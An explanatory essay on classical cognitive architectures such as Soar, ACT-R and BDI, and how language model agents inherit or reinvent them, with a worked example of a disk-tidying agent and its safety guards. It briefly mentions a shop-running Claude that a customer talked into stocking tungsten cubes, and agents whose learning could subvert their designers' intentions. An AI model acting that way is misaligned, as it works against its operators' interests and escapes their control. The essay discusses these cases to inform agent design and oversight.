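# Classical Cognitive Architectures in Language Model Agents, and What Alignment Can Learn from Them

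## What are cognitive architectures and language model agents?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, processes and control rules for intelligent behaviour across many tasks. Psychologists and computer scientists have built them since the 1970s, some as theories of the human mind and some as frameworks for robots and software. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, put the number of architectures at more than a hundred. A language model agent is a newer kind of program that repeatedly calls a language model (a neural network that continues text) and carries out the actions the model proposes. Such a program needs somewhere to keep facts, some form of goal and a way to decide what to do next, and the older architectures contain explicit designs for all of these.

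### One design for the whole mind

The idea owes most to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes his career as the pursuit of a single question, the nature of the mind. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a commentary on a psychology symposium, Newell (1973) complained that his colleagues' experiments were excellent but did not combine into a larger understanding. He listed 59 phenomena being studied and 24 either-or questions, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing, and doubted that thirty more years of the same work would settle much.

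Newell thought the missing piece was the control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. People can do the same task by different methods, so a theory that lists the mental operations but leaves out the control can explain almost any result after the fact. One remedy he proposed was to build a single system that would take the instructions for many different experiments and perform them all.

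That single system needs a part that stays the same from task to task. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, call this part the architecture and define it as "the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". They compare it to computer hardware, which stays the same while the programs change. The goal, the situation and the system's knowledge matter at least as much to behaviour as the architecture does. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), learning adds only to the knowledge and cannot alter the architecture's modules or the connections between them.

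### Production systems

In 1973 Newell knew of only one model of human control processes, the production system. A production is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match working memory, the small, current store on which the system makes its decisions. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon had used a thermostat as an illustration, which Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reprint. Three of its four rules are enough here, with temperatures in Fahrenheit:

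```
IF temperature < 70 AND furnace is off  THEN turn on furnace
IF temperature > 72 AND furnace is on   THEN turn off furnace
IF temperature < 32                     THEN call for repairs; turn on electric heater
```

In each cycle, the system compares every rule with working memory, selects one that matches and carries out its action. It then repeats the process with the updated working memory. If the furnace is off at 65 degrees, only the rule for turning it on matches. At 30 degrees, the repair rule also matches, and the system has to choose between them.

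Researchers call this choice conflict resolution. Schunn and Klahr, in *Stances*, list the early methods: prefer the rule whose conditions concern the newest facts, prefer the rule with the most conditions, or rank the rules in advance. Later systems also counted how often each rule had led to success. The method matters even for a thermostat. If the rule with more conditions wins, the system turns on the furnace first and calls for repairs one cycle later. If the repair rule always ranks highest, the system may keep calling for repairs and never turn on the furnace, unless something also stops a rule from firing twice on the same facts. Even someone who knows all the rules therefore cannot predict the system's behaviour without knowing the control structure, which was Newell's complaint about psychology.

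### Kinds of memory

Most of these designs have long-term memory stores as well as working memory, and the names of these stores also appear in writing about language model agents. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do things, which in a production system means the rules. Semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds the agent's past experiences.

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes an exercise that uses working, semantic, episodic and procedural memory. The reader imagines the word WOW, turns it upside down to get MOM, and says when they last saw that person's sister. Working memory holds the turned word. Semantic memory supplies the identity of the mother's sister, and episodic memory supplies the last meeting with her. Procedural memory contains the rules that interpret each instruction and start each retrieval. In a language model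 agent, the closest equivalent of working memory is the context window, the text that the model receives in a single call.

### Four designs

Soar is a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) offered it as an example of a single theory for all of cognition and applied it to tasks from typing to logic puzzles. Soar's rules propose candidate actions, called operators, and record preferences among them. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to select an operator. When the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar registers an impasse and opens a sub-problem, and a mechanism called chunking turns the solution into a new rule.

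ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his collaborators, follows experimental data on people more closely. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which separate modules handle vision, movement, memory and goals. A central production system can access only a small buffer in each module, and it fires one rule per cycle of about 50 milliseconds. ACT-R computes each memory's activation from its past use and the present context, and this number determines how available the memory is.

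The idea of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents comes from philosophy. In 1987, Michael Bratman proposed that rational agents have intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Intentions are plans that agents have committed to and do not constantly reconsider. Rao and Georgeff (1995) turned this idea into a software design and described a BDI air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport.

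Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, began as an account of consciousness. In the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for one small shared store, which then broadcasts the winning content to all of them.

Interest in these architectures within AI had declined well before language models arrived. According to Sumers and colleagues, this was because the systems worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe and needed many rules written in advance. Language models ease both problems because they accept arbitrary text and learn a lot of general knowledge in training.

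### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The ordinary code around it, the scaffold, turns it into an agent by running a loop:

1. Assemble the context: the instructions, the task and a record of events so far.
2. Call the model with that context.
3. Parse the reply to find an action in a format that the code recognises.
4. Execute the action.
5. Record the result, and return to step 1.

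The loop ends when the model produces a finishing action or the code reaches a limit on the number of steps. In the plain version, the model's weights stay the same throughout, and only text carries over between calls. If the scaffold leaves a fact out of the context at step 1, the model has to work without it.

The simplest well-known case is ReAct, short for "reason and act". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from a standard description of an agent. At time $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the sequence of its observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, and it picks its next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all pieces of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the agent and returns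 no observation. It only lengthens the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, so that later calls to the model include the thought.

For questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model had three external actions. It could search for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. The prompt contained six worked examples in which a person had written thoughts between the actions. In household and shopping tasks that took many actions, the model determined when to insert a thought.

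Yao and colleagues then labelled 200 transcripts by hand, half from ReAct and half from a model that reasoned step by step without access to Wikipedia. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of ReAct's. However, faulty reasoning made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the reasoning-only model's. In one frequent pattern, ReAct got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

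It is less clear why the thoughts helped than the original paper suggested. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on planning tasks, including a text game of household chores, and attributes the gains to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Alternating thoughts with actions did not explain the gains, nor did the particular content of the thoughts, and changes as small as replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. Both papers studied models that depended on worked examples, so their results are probably weak evidence of how well current agents perform. They are still a reason not to assume that a thought drives the action that follows it.

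ReAct's loop of thought, tool call and observation is still in use. Wray and colleagues call ReAct foundational and point to its inclusion in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same loop for industrial 3D printing.

### Three concerns and a shared disk

Suppose a team asks an agent to tidy a shared disk. The agent can list, read, move, and delete files, and it can check a backup log. It must never delete a file that has no backup.

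AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and three of its concerns apply to this agent. One is interpretability, or whether we can tell why the agent acted. If a production system deletes a budget spreadsheet, an engineer can look up the rule that fired and the facts it matched. Sumers and colleagues contrast such readable rules with the billions of uninterpretable parameters in a language model, whose outputs also vary at random. A ReAct agent does record its thoughts, which Yao and colleagues present as a way for people to see the basis of a decision. That works only to the extent that the thoughts are faithful, meaning that they reflect what caused the output.

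Goal specification is the question of whether we can state what we want. "Tidy" is obviously vague. The backup rule is also ambiguous, though it looks exact, because it doesn't specify whether a second copy on the same disk counts, or a copy from before last week's edits.

Control concerns whether we can limit or stop the agent. Yao and colleagues propose that a person can correct an agent mid-task by editing one of its thoughts, but this gives the person only weak influence because the model still produces the next action. Blocking a deletion requires authority, which is the power to make or prevent a change of state rather than suggest one. Progress on interpretability does not automatically bring control, because an agent could leave a perfect record of its reasons for deleting the spreadsheet even if nobody could prevent the deletion.

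In a production system along the lines of Soar, the backup rule would be the middle one of these:

```
IF file unused for a year                              THEN propose delete(file)
IF delete(file) proposed AND no confirmed backup       THEN reject delete(file)
IF delete(file) selected                               THEN send delete command
```

In a block-stacking task, Laird uses a rule of the same form to reject any operator that would move a block already in the tower. The fixed decision procedure does not select a rejected operator, however many other rules prefer it to the alternatives. The condition for deleting files should be worded as "no confirmed backup" rather than "the log shows no backup", because the second wording would allow the deletion of a file whose status nobody had checked. Even then, if the log is out of date, the system can obey every rule and still delete the only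 copy.

In a language model agent, the rule is usually a sentence in the prompt:

```
You tidy the team's shared disk. Delete files that nobody has used for a year.
Never delete a file that has no backup.
```

That sentence enters the context at step 1 of the loop, alongside file listings and earlier results that may run to thousands of words. It makes a deletion without a backup less likely at step 2, probably much less likely with a capable model. The model can also handle cases that the three productions cannot, such as a note inside a folder saying that the backups have moved. But steps 3 and 4 don't depend on the sentence, so if the model outputs a well-formed delete command, the code runs it even if no backup exists. An engineer can instead put the rule between those two steps, as a line of code that checks the log and refuses the command. The rule then holds whatever the model outputs,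 provided that the log is right and the agent has no other way to delete a file.

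## Did language model agents inherit the old designs or reinvent them?

In the spring of 2023, some language model agents inherited the old designs and others reinvented them, within weeks of each other. Researchers at Stanford and Google published agents that they placed in the tradition of Soar and ACT-R. Independent programmers put GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, into a loop with a memory, apparently without that tradition in mind.

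### The agents of 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, whose small company applies software techniques from video games to other fields, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes programs of this kind as combining GPT-4 with LangChain, a toolkit for linking prompts together, and a database that served as memory. The investor Yohei Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and tried to automate the whole job. A friend named the result BabyAGI. Nakajima's original version did not carry out its own proposals, but other developers soon added that ability. Kahn's account of the two programs' origins does not mention cognitive science.

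*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, April 2023) has different origins. It describes a small game town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. The scaffold kept a "memory stream" for each character, a running record of its experiences in plain English. Before a character acted, the scaffold scored its memories for recency, importance and relevance and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. From time to time the model also wrote "reflections", more general conclusions drawn from the memories, and the scaffold added these to the stream along with the character's plans. When the researchers told one character that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party, the others spread the invitation over two days and several turned up. The characters were less believable in interviews when the researchers cut off their access to memory, reflection or planning.

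Park and colleagues credit Newell with pioneering cognitive architectures and name earlier game characters and simulated fighter pilots that ran on Soar. Those programs already had short-term and long-term memories and a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting. So Park and colleagues knowingly revived the old designs, although loosely. Wray and colleagues compared the memory stream with a checklist for episodic memory from earlier architecture research. The memories are autobiographical, as the checklist requires. But Park's characters cannot deliberately search their own past, and reflection starts after a fixed amount of experience, such as 100 observations, whether or not an event has just ended.

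The excitement of that spring did not last. In November, LangChain co-founder Harrison Chase (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture* that freely looping agents were not reliable enough for serious applications, and that nearly all the useful "autonomous agents" had much more rigid control. One of them, GPT-Researcher, generated sub-questions, found links for each, summarised the links and combined the summaries into a report, always in that order. In a later interview that accompanies Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said that running models in a loop finally works, especially for coding and research, partly because the models have improved.

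### From rewriting strings to controlling a model

In September 2023, after the first excitement but before Chase's sober review, Sumers and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why classical cognitive architectures should suit language model agents. The argument for their framework, CoALA, starts with strings of symbols.

In 1943 the logician Emil Post described logical systems as sets of rules for turning one string into another. A rule $XYZ \rightarrow XWZ$ permits the replacement of $Y$ by $W$ between $X$ and $Z$. Such rules only determine which strings are reachable. To get an algorithm, one also needs control flow, or what Newell called the control structure. Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with three rules that divide a number by five, where the number is a row of strokes:

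```
1.  *|||||     →  |*
2.  *          →  *     and stop
3.  (nothing)  →  *
```

The system always applies the highest rule that matches. Eleven strokes contain no asterisk, so rule 3 puts one at the front. Rule 1 then applies twice, each time replacing five strokes on the right of the asterisk with one on the left, which leaves `||*|`. With only one stroke on the right, rule 1 no longer matches, so rule 2 ends the run with the answer, 2 remainder 1. If rule 2 came before rule 1, the system would stop as soon as it had an asterisk and return 0 remainder 11.

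Newell and others then let the conditions of the rules refer to goals and facts about the world, and cognitive architectures supplied much more elaborate control than a ranked list. The next step in the argument brings in the language model. If $X$ is a prompt and $Y_i$ a possible continuation, producing the continuation is also a rewrite, $X \rightarrow X\,Y_i$. The model assigns each rewrite a probability $P(Y_i \mid X)$ and samples one of them. On this view a language model is a probabilistic production system, and prompting techniques are simple control flow. In self-critique, for instance, a question $Q$ grows by an answer, a criticism and a second answer:

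$$Q \rightsquigarrow QA \rightsquigarrow QAC \rightsquigarrow QACA$$

Developers had thus begun to build control structures around a program that rewrites strings, as AI researchers had done half a century earlier. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the mature versions of those earlier structures might also work for language models.

"Might" is the right word, because the last step is an analogy. Rewriting strings is weak evidence that two systems are related, since rules like the three above can express any computation and almost every program would then count as related to Soar. It also matters for control that a production system can reach a point where no rule matches (Rule 1, for example, applies only if five strokes follow an asterisk), which signals that the system has run out of knowledge. A language model returns some continuation for any prompt, so the scaffold gets no such signal.

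CoALA is more useful than this argument for it. It sorts an agent's actions into external ones, such as deleting a file, and three internal kinds. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning uses the model to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. The plain loop mostly skips evaluation, since the model proposes a single action and the code runs it. An agent tidying a shared disk could instead propose several deletions and score each one before deleting anything.

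The framework also places the agent's procedural memory in both the model's weights and the scaffold's code. Sumers and colleagues regard learning that changes either as much riskier than storing a new fact or experience, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

### What developers meant by the term

Developers had meanwhile given the phrase "cognitive architecture" a new use. In 2023, Chase used it for "the orchestration of an LLM application" and credited the phrase to Flo Crivello, who ran an agent start-up. In *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, Chase (2024) defined it as the flow of code, prompts and model calls between a user's input and the response.

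The posts rank such flows by how much the model determines. A single call ranks lowest, and a fixed chain of calls ranks next. In a router, the model picks the next step. A state machine adds a loop, but the code still lists the permitted transitions. In a full agent, the model determines the transitions too. This scale is practical and bears on how much authority the model has. For example, a state machine for the shared disk could allow "delete" only after "check backup".

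Chase's use of the term differs greatly from Newell's fixed set of mechanisms and from ACT-R, which its developers tested against data on people. Chase expected developers to experiment with cognitive architectures as often as they did with prompts. Investors adopted this usage, and Sequoia Capital's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* recommends building an architecture for the individual application. After readers objected, Chase added a note to the 2024 post saying that the phrase has a rich history and that the older definition is more comprehensive. Later posts on the LangChain blog favour the terms "context engineering" and "deep agents". The shared name is therefore poor evidence that language model agents inherited the older designs.

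### The complaint from the older agents community

This somewhat irritated researchers who had worked on software agents since the 1990s. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is a new label for intelligent agents, which Wooldridge and Jennings had defined by 1995 as systems capable of flexible, autonomous action in an environment. People who don't know the earlier work may repeat its mistakes. For example, developers have been surprised when language model agents get stuck asking each other questions, and Botti thinks existing work on coordination could explain many such cases. Botti also concedes that language models have a new ability to take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write code for them, whereas a hand-coded BDI agent has a fixed library of plans.

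Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, list ten concepts from the older field and judge how far agentic AI has each. They count six as missing or nearly missing, including explicit intentions, negotiation and trust. The other four, such as communication protocols, exist only in a shallow or improvised form. In one example of what a protocol adds, someone who wants to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should answer if it already has the time on record, but it should not ask the visitor on this person's behalf. Older agent languages have separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out. In ordinary English both are the same question, so the receiving model has to guess which is meant. Dignum and Dignum partly blame their own community for failing to communicate its work.

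The most pointed example comes from an August 2025 discussion, Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner* (2025). Sarit Kraus, of Bar-Ilan University, had heard of a recent paper that reinvented the Contract Net with language models as the bidders. In the original method, from 1980, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards a contract. Kraus's doctoral project, a program for the board game Diplomacy, had already divided the work among sub-agents such as a strategist and a foreign minister. Michael Littman, of Brown University, compared language models to a powerful new programming language that leaves the hard problems unsolved. As evidence, he cited a shop-running version of Anthropic's Claude that a customer talked into stocking tungsten cubes.

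Tom Dietterich, of Oregon State University, argued that most of these systems are not agents but computer programs with no more autonomy than any other. In Dietterich's account, engineers found that a single model call works less well when its context fills up with unrelated material, so they split the job into several calls and chained them together.

That explanation fits the fixed chains Chase described in 2023 very well, but it fits less well now that models in a loop choose their own steps over long tasks. The explanation does suggest why so many designs look alike without anyone having copied them. A small working store, whether it is Soar's working memory or a context window, forces a designer to keep most information elsewhere and fetch it when needed. Dietterich did not mean "just a program" as a dismissal, and later in the Robohub discussion called narrow components almost the only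 hope of proving such a system correct.

### Recurring patterns and deliberate templates

If designers with similar problems arrive at similar solutions, those solutions are worth cataloguing. Wray and colleagues catalogue them as "cognitive design patterns", by analogy with the design patterns of software engineering. Each pattern describes a function without specifying the algorithm that performs it. The table below combines their lists for the older architectures and for language model agents, slightly shortened.

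| Pattern | Older designs | Language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observe, decide, act | BDI: analyse, commit, execute; Soar: propose, decide, apply | ReAct, Reflexion |
| Three-stage commitment | BDI: desire, intention, reconsideration; Soar: proposal, selection, retraction | None listed |
| Splitting a task into parts | BDI: task networks; Soar: sub-problems after some impasses | Voyager, Tree of Thoughts |
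| Short-term memory | ACT-R: buffers; Soar: working memory | MemGPT |
| Memory for facts | ACT-R and Soar: semantic memory | A-MEM, MemoryBank |
| Memory for events | Soar: episodic memory | Generative Agents, MemoryBank |
| Memory for skills | ACT-R and Soar: productions; BDI: plans | Voyager |
| Storing the result of reasoning for reuse | ACT-R: production compilation; Soar: chunking | Voyager, ExpeL, Reflexion |

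The right-hand column includes partial matches because Wray and colleagues deliberately count them. Voyager, for instance, plays Minecraft and saves working skills as code, which comes fairly close to compiled knowledge. Reflexion saves written notes on its failures, and these help mainly when it tries the same task again.

The empty cell, ReAct's entry for three-stage commitment, is more informative. In this pattern, an agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later checks whether to keep it. ReAct goes from thought to action without a commitment step. Wray and colleagues ask whether adding one would improve its results, but they do not test this. One of the three, John Laird, also co-created Soar, so it is unsurprising that the catalogue resembles a list of Soar's components. Still, experiments could settle whether filling the gaps found with it would help.

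*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should borrow these templates deliberately. It objects that CoALA organises existing agents but leaves open how to build one. The number of possible arrangements of model calls is far too large to search by brute force, and people working in areas such as healthcare rarely have the data for such a search. A theory of how people do the task, or an established algorithm for it, already specifies the parts and their order.

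They define a template as a directed graph without cycles, $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{E})$. Each vertex in $\mathcal{V}$ is a language model or a tool, treated as a function from text to a probability distribution over texts. The edges $\mathcal{E}$ carry outputs forward, and a module can run once all the modules that feed it have finished. One example helps a user word a difficult message and draws on a theory in which speakers imagine how listeners will react. It has five modules:

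$$\mathcal{V} = \{\text{advisor}, \text{generator}, \text{profiler}, \text{simulator}, \text{aggregator}\}$$

The advisor lists pieces of advice, and the generator drafts messages from combinations of them. The profiler describes the likely audiences, the simulator predicts their reactions to each draft, and the aggregator picks the best draft. Human judges preferred the full system's messages to those of simpler versions. A second example, a planner with six modules based on functions of the prefrontal cortex, did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

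These successes show that a psychological theory can yield a working design, but not that such a design beats the alternatives. Liu and colleagues collect favourable cases and do not compare templates with designs found by automatic search, though they acknowledge that such searches also succeed. Their definition of a template is also very permissive. A single reasoning model counts as a template with one vertex because its long chains of thought resemble people thinking aloud, and by that standard it's hard to name an agent that has no template. Because the graph has no cycles, any information that must persist has to leave as output and return as input on the next run. The template therefore covers only one pass, and the scaffold still has to provide the loop around it, where Soar and BDI have most of their control.

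### Separating lineage from depth

The dispute over reinvention confuses where a mechanism came from with how much of it works in the new system. Fan and Lan (2026) code the two separately in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. Their review, with a cut-off of 26 July 2026, covers ten old architectures, eight general runtimes for language model agents (such as LangGraph), and 42 recent systems that each implement a particular mechanism. They compare mechanisms rather than labels, and count an operation only if it reads some explicit state, has an identifiable trigger and controls what happens next.

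Four codes describe the relation to the old design:

- E1: the new work names the old architecture and connects it to the mechanism.
- E2: the new system implements a matching structure of state and control.
- E3: it solves the same control problem with a different internal organisation.
- E4: the organisation looks similar, but there is no evidence of transfer.

Five more codes describe depth. The right-hand column applies them to an example in which the disk-tidying agent should have something like a BDI intention, a commitment to finish the finance folder before it starts on another.

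| Code | What exists | In the disk agent |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The prompt has a heading "Intentions" |
| D1 | A callable operation | The model can call a function that saves an intention |
| D2 | Explicit state and components | The scaffold keeps a record with goal, plan and status |
| D3 | A trigger that carries out the control action | Code refuses work on other folders until the record is closed |
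| D4 | Outcomes change later control | Results of earlier jobs alter when the code closes a record |

An agent can score high on one scale and low on the other. If a developer cites Bratman but only adds a heading to the prompt, the agent scores E1 and D0. A developer who has never heard of BDI can build a D3 agent with a few lines of code. Fan and Lan observe that agents often stay at D2 rather than D3 because they keep a record that nothing in the system has to follow.

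They find that much of the old designs has carried over, but unevenly and often without documented inheritance. For six of the ten old architectures, at least one modern system reaches D4 on some mechanism. For three others the highest level reached is D3, and for Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from the 1970s, it is D2. E1 appears for only one architecture, BDI, while E3 appears for eight. On this evidence, the older community is right that its problems have returned, but "reinvented" is often more accurate than "copied without credit".

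Fan and Lan call these numbers provisional. A single coder assigned them, and Fan and Lan report no check by a second person. Some are inconsistent within the paper. A hybrid of BDI and a language model is the example of E2 in the coding rules but gets E1 in the results, and a runtime called AIOS is E4 in the rules but E3 in the results. The depth scores record the best case found for each architecture, so they don't measure how common a mechanism is in agents that people use. The lineage codes depend on what developers wrote down, so someone who learned about production systems in a university course but never cited them would look like an independent inventor.

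The finding about what is missing probably depends less on individual codes. Fan and Lan found modern examples of most of the separate mechanisms, but gaps in the connections between them. They started with six combinations that older architectures specify and no modern system seemed to have. They dropped one after finding GraSP, a system that selects skills, verifies each step, attempts limited repairs and otherwise replans. The remaining five include Soar's link between a recognised impasse, a protected sub-problem and a reusable rule. Fan and Lan offer these as hypotheses to test and do not assume that the old combinations would improve performance. They attribute part of the gap to engineering, because modern runtimes consist of replaceable components with separate owners, and a memory policy cannot interrupt a tool scheduler unless the two share state and rules about which has authority.

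Memory has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, concludes that the field took the names of the old memory types without the boundaries between them. Soar keeps facts, events and rules in separate stores, each with its own operations. Many language model agents keep all three as text in one store, with tags to tell them apart. SkillOps, which is in Fan and Lan's corpus, is an exception because it attaches typed conditions and validators to each stored skill. With a single store of text, the disk agent might save the fact "the finance folder has a backup" beside the lesson "old files in the finance folder are safe to delete". If someone later removes the backup and the agent corrects only the fact, the lesson remains, and the next retrieval can put it back into the prompt.

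## What carries over from Soar when rules become prompts?

Soar would treat the stale lesson about the finance folder differently. If a Soar agent had learned to delete old files there because a backup existed, the learned rule would normally include the backup as a condition and would stop matching once working memory no longer recorded one. A lesson in a text store has no conditions for the scaffold to check. Soar's learned rules have them because of how Soar makes decisions and what it does when it cannot make one.

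### The decision cycle

In the thermostat example, rules competed and one fired per cycle. In Soar every matching rule fires, and the competition is between operators. Laird divides the cycle into five phases. For a disk agent that can also archive a file, meaning that it moves the file to slower and cheaper storage, they look like this:

1. Input. Soar adds new facts to working memory, such as a file listing or entries from the backup log.
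2. Elaboration. Rules draw conclusions from the facts ("nobody has used this file for a year"), propose operators and compare the proposals. They fire in parallel, wave after wave, until nothing more changes.
3. Selection. A fixed procedure picks one operator.
4. Application. Rules that match the selected operator carry it out, for example by writing a delete command.
5. Output. Soar sends the command to the disk.

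In Soar, the results of the elaboration phase last only while the rules that produced them still match. If a colleague opens the budget spreadsheet, the proposal to delete it disappears without a separate rule to remove it. Changes from the application phase persist. In a ReAct agent, everything persists by default. A thought such as "this file is unused" stays in the context after it stops being true, and the model has to detect the contradiction.

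Rules compare proposals by creating preferences. An "acceptable" preference makes an operator a candidate. "Better" and "worse" rank it against one other candidate, "best" and "worst" against all the others, and "indifferent" means that any of the candidates will do. "Reject" and "prohibit" remove a candidate, while "require" marks an operator as necessary to achieve the goal.

The Soar manual gives the order in which the fixed procedure reads these preferences. It looks for a required operator first. If there is none, it removes prohibited and rejected candidates, then any candidate that is worse than another, and it considers "best", "worst" and "indifferent" last. This order matters for safety rules. A required operator wins at once unless some rule also prohibits it, so Soar can select an operator that another rule has merely rejected. The backup rule for the shared disk should therefore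 prohibit the deletion, in case someone later adds a rule that requires it, perhaps to meet a privacy deadline. (Whether a prohibition holds when it is a sentence in a prompt is a separate problem.)

Soar can also learn from reward by adjusting numbers that weight the choice between candidates. Laird points out that Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences do not settle the choice. So a programmer can write rules that prevent a robot from colliding with things from the start, and reward then tunes only the choices those rules leave open.

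### Impasses and substates

Suppose that the engineer has left out the backup rule and written only two proposals:

```
IF file unused for a year  THEN propose archive(file)
IF file unused for a year  THEN propose delete(file)
```

A language model in this position would normally output one of the two commands. Soar registers a tie, because it has two candidates and nothing to rank them. A tie is one of four types of impasse listed in the Soar manual, and another, the no-change impasse, has two forms.

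| Impasse | On the shared disk | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | "Archive" and "delete" are both candidates, and nothing ranks them | A preference for one, the removal of one, or a statement that either will do |
| Conflict | One rule ranks "archive" above "delete", and another does the reverse | Requiring one of them or removing one |
| Constraint failure | One rule requires the deletion, and another prohibits it | No further preference; one of the clashing preferences has to lapse |
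| State no-change | No rule proposes anything for an unfamiliar kind of file | A new proposal |
| Operator no-change | The agent selects "tidy folder", but no rule carries it out | Smaller operators that do the job, or a change that leads to another choice |

In each case Soar opens a substate, a separate area of working memory for resolving the impasse. The substate starts with a description of what went wrong. For a tie, as the Soar tutorial shows, this includes an entry for each tied operator, and the agent applies an evaluation operator to each one. The agent can, for example, evaluate them by retrieving memories, simulating the outcome of each option or asking for outside advice. The substate uses the same decision cycle with its own preferences, so it can reach its own impasse and open another substate below it.

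Soar also restricts what a substate can do. Rules in a substate can read everything in the states above, but they can reach perception and motor commands only through the top state, where other rules can monitor that contact. When the impasse ends, Soar deletes everything in the substate except the results. If the facts behind the substate's reasoning change halfway through, Soar can discard it and start a new one. For example, if a colleague opens the file in the meantime, both proposals and the tie between them disappear, and Soar learns nothing from the episode.

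Suppose the top state already contains the backup log's entries for the budget spreadsheet. The evaluation operator for "delete" finds a copy on another disk, made after the last edit, and marks the deletion as safe. Another rule turns that mark into a preference, "delete is better than archive", and attaches it to the top state. This breaks the tie, so Soar selects the deletion.

### Chunking

As soon as that preference appears in the top state, chunking builds a rule from it. The preference came from a rule that tested the mark "safe". The mark existed only inside the substate, so Soar goes back to the rule that created it. That rule had tested the log entry, the two disks and the two dates, all of which belong to the top state. These facts become the conditions:

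```
IF   archive(file) and delete(file) are both proposed
AND  the log lists a copy of file
AND  the copy is on a different disk from file
AND  the copy is newer than the last edit of file
THEN delete(file) is better than archive(file)
```

The next time, this rule fires during elaboration and no tie arises. The rule has a variable in place of the spreadsheet's name, and it compares the dates instead of requiring specific ones. Older versions of Soar kept most of the exact values, so their rule would have applied only to copies with the same dates, and therefore almost never. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, describes an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 and only 8 in version 9.6, because the newer rules were much more general.

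Chunking requires the decisions inside the substate to be deterministic, so that the same situation always leads to the same result. Laird therefore excludes decisions that depended on numeric preferences. The requirement becomes important once a language model is involved. Procedural learning is also off by default.

### Overgeneral and expensive rules

A chunk can be too general if the result depended on something the trace did not record. Suppose the substate also looks for links to the file from other documents and marks the file "needed" if it finds any. The final rule favours deletion if the backup is safe and there is no "needed" mark. Nothing links to the budget spreadsheet, so no mark appears. Soar cannot trace back from a mark that never existed, so the chunk leaves out tests for the absence of something inside the substate. The chunk would therefore favour deleting any file with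 a safe backup, including files that other documents link to.

A chunk can also leave out the order in which the agent tried things. Suppose an operator inside the substate has a "worst" preference, so Soar selects it only after all the others have failed. Its result may be correct only because the others failed first, and a plain chunk does not include that fact. In the original theory, preferences inside a substate would speed up the search without affecting whether its result was correct, so chunking could ignore them. In practice, programmers did put part of the correctness test into preferences. Soar can now trace back through the preferences that mattered, which makes the rules more specific. Laird says the current version ensures that rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. The manual is a little more cautious and still warns about the missing tests for absence.

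Leaving out preferences can make a rule slow to match as well as wrong. By 1990 Soar's researchers had found chunks that reduced the number of steps but increased the total running time. In one case, an agent searched for a path across a grid. With good preferences, it went almost straight to the goal, in time proportional to the length of the path. The chunk left out the preferences and kept only the general pattern of a path of that length, so matching it meant searching through every such path. If each point offers three ways onward, there are up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths of ten steps.

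This is a case of what machine learning researchers call the utility problem, in which learned knowledge can take more computation to consult than it saves. One remedy is to restrict how complex a learned rule's conditions can be, which limits the computation needed for matching but makes the rules less expressive. Laird reports that building the chunks, by contrast, adds minimal overhead and that the gains are much larger.

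### Stored reflections and skill libraries

Wray and colleagues argue that saving the results of reasoning has become more attractive since 2024, because reasoning models use so much computation on each answer. They treat Reflexion, ExpeL and Voyager as partial counterparts of Soar's chunking.

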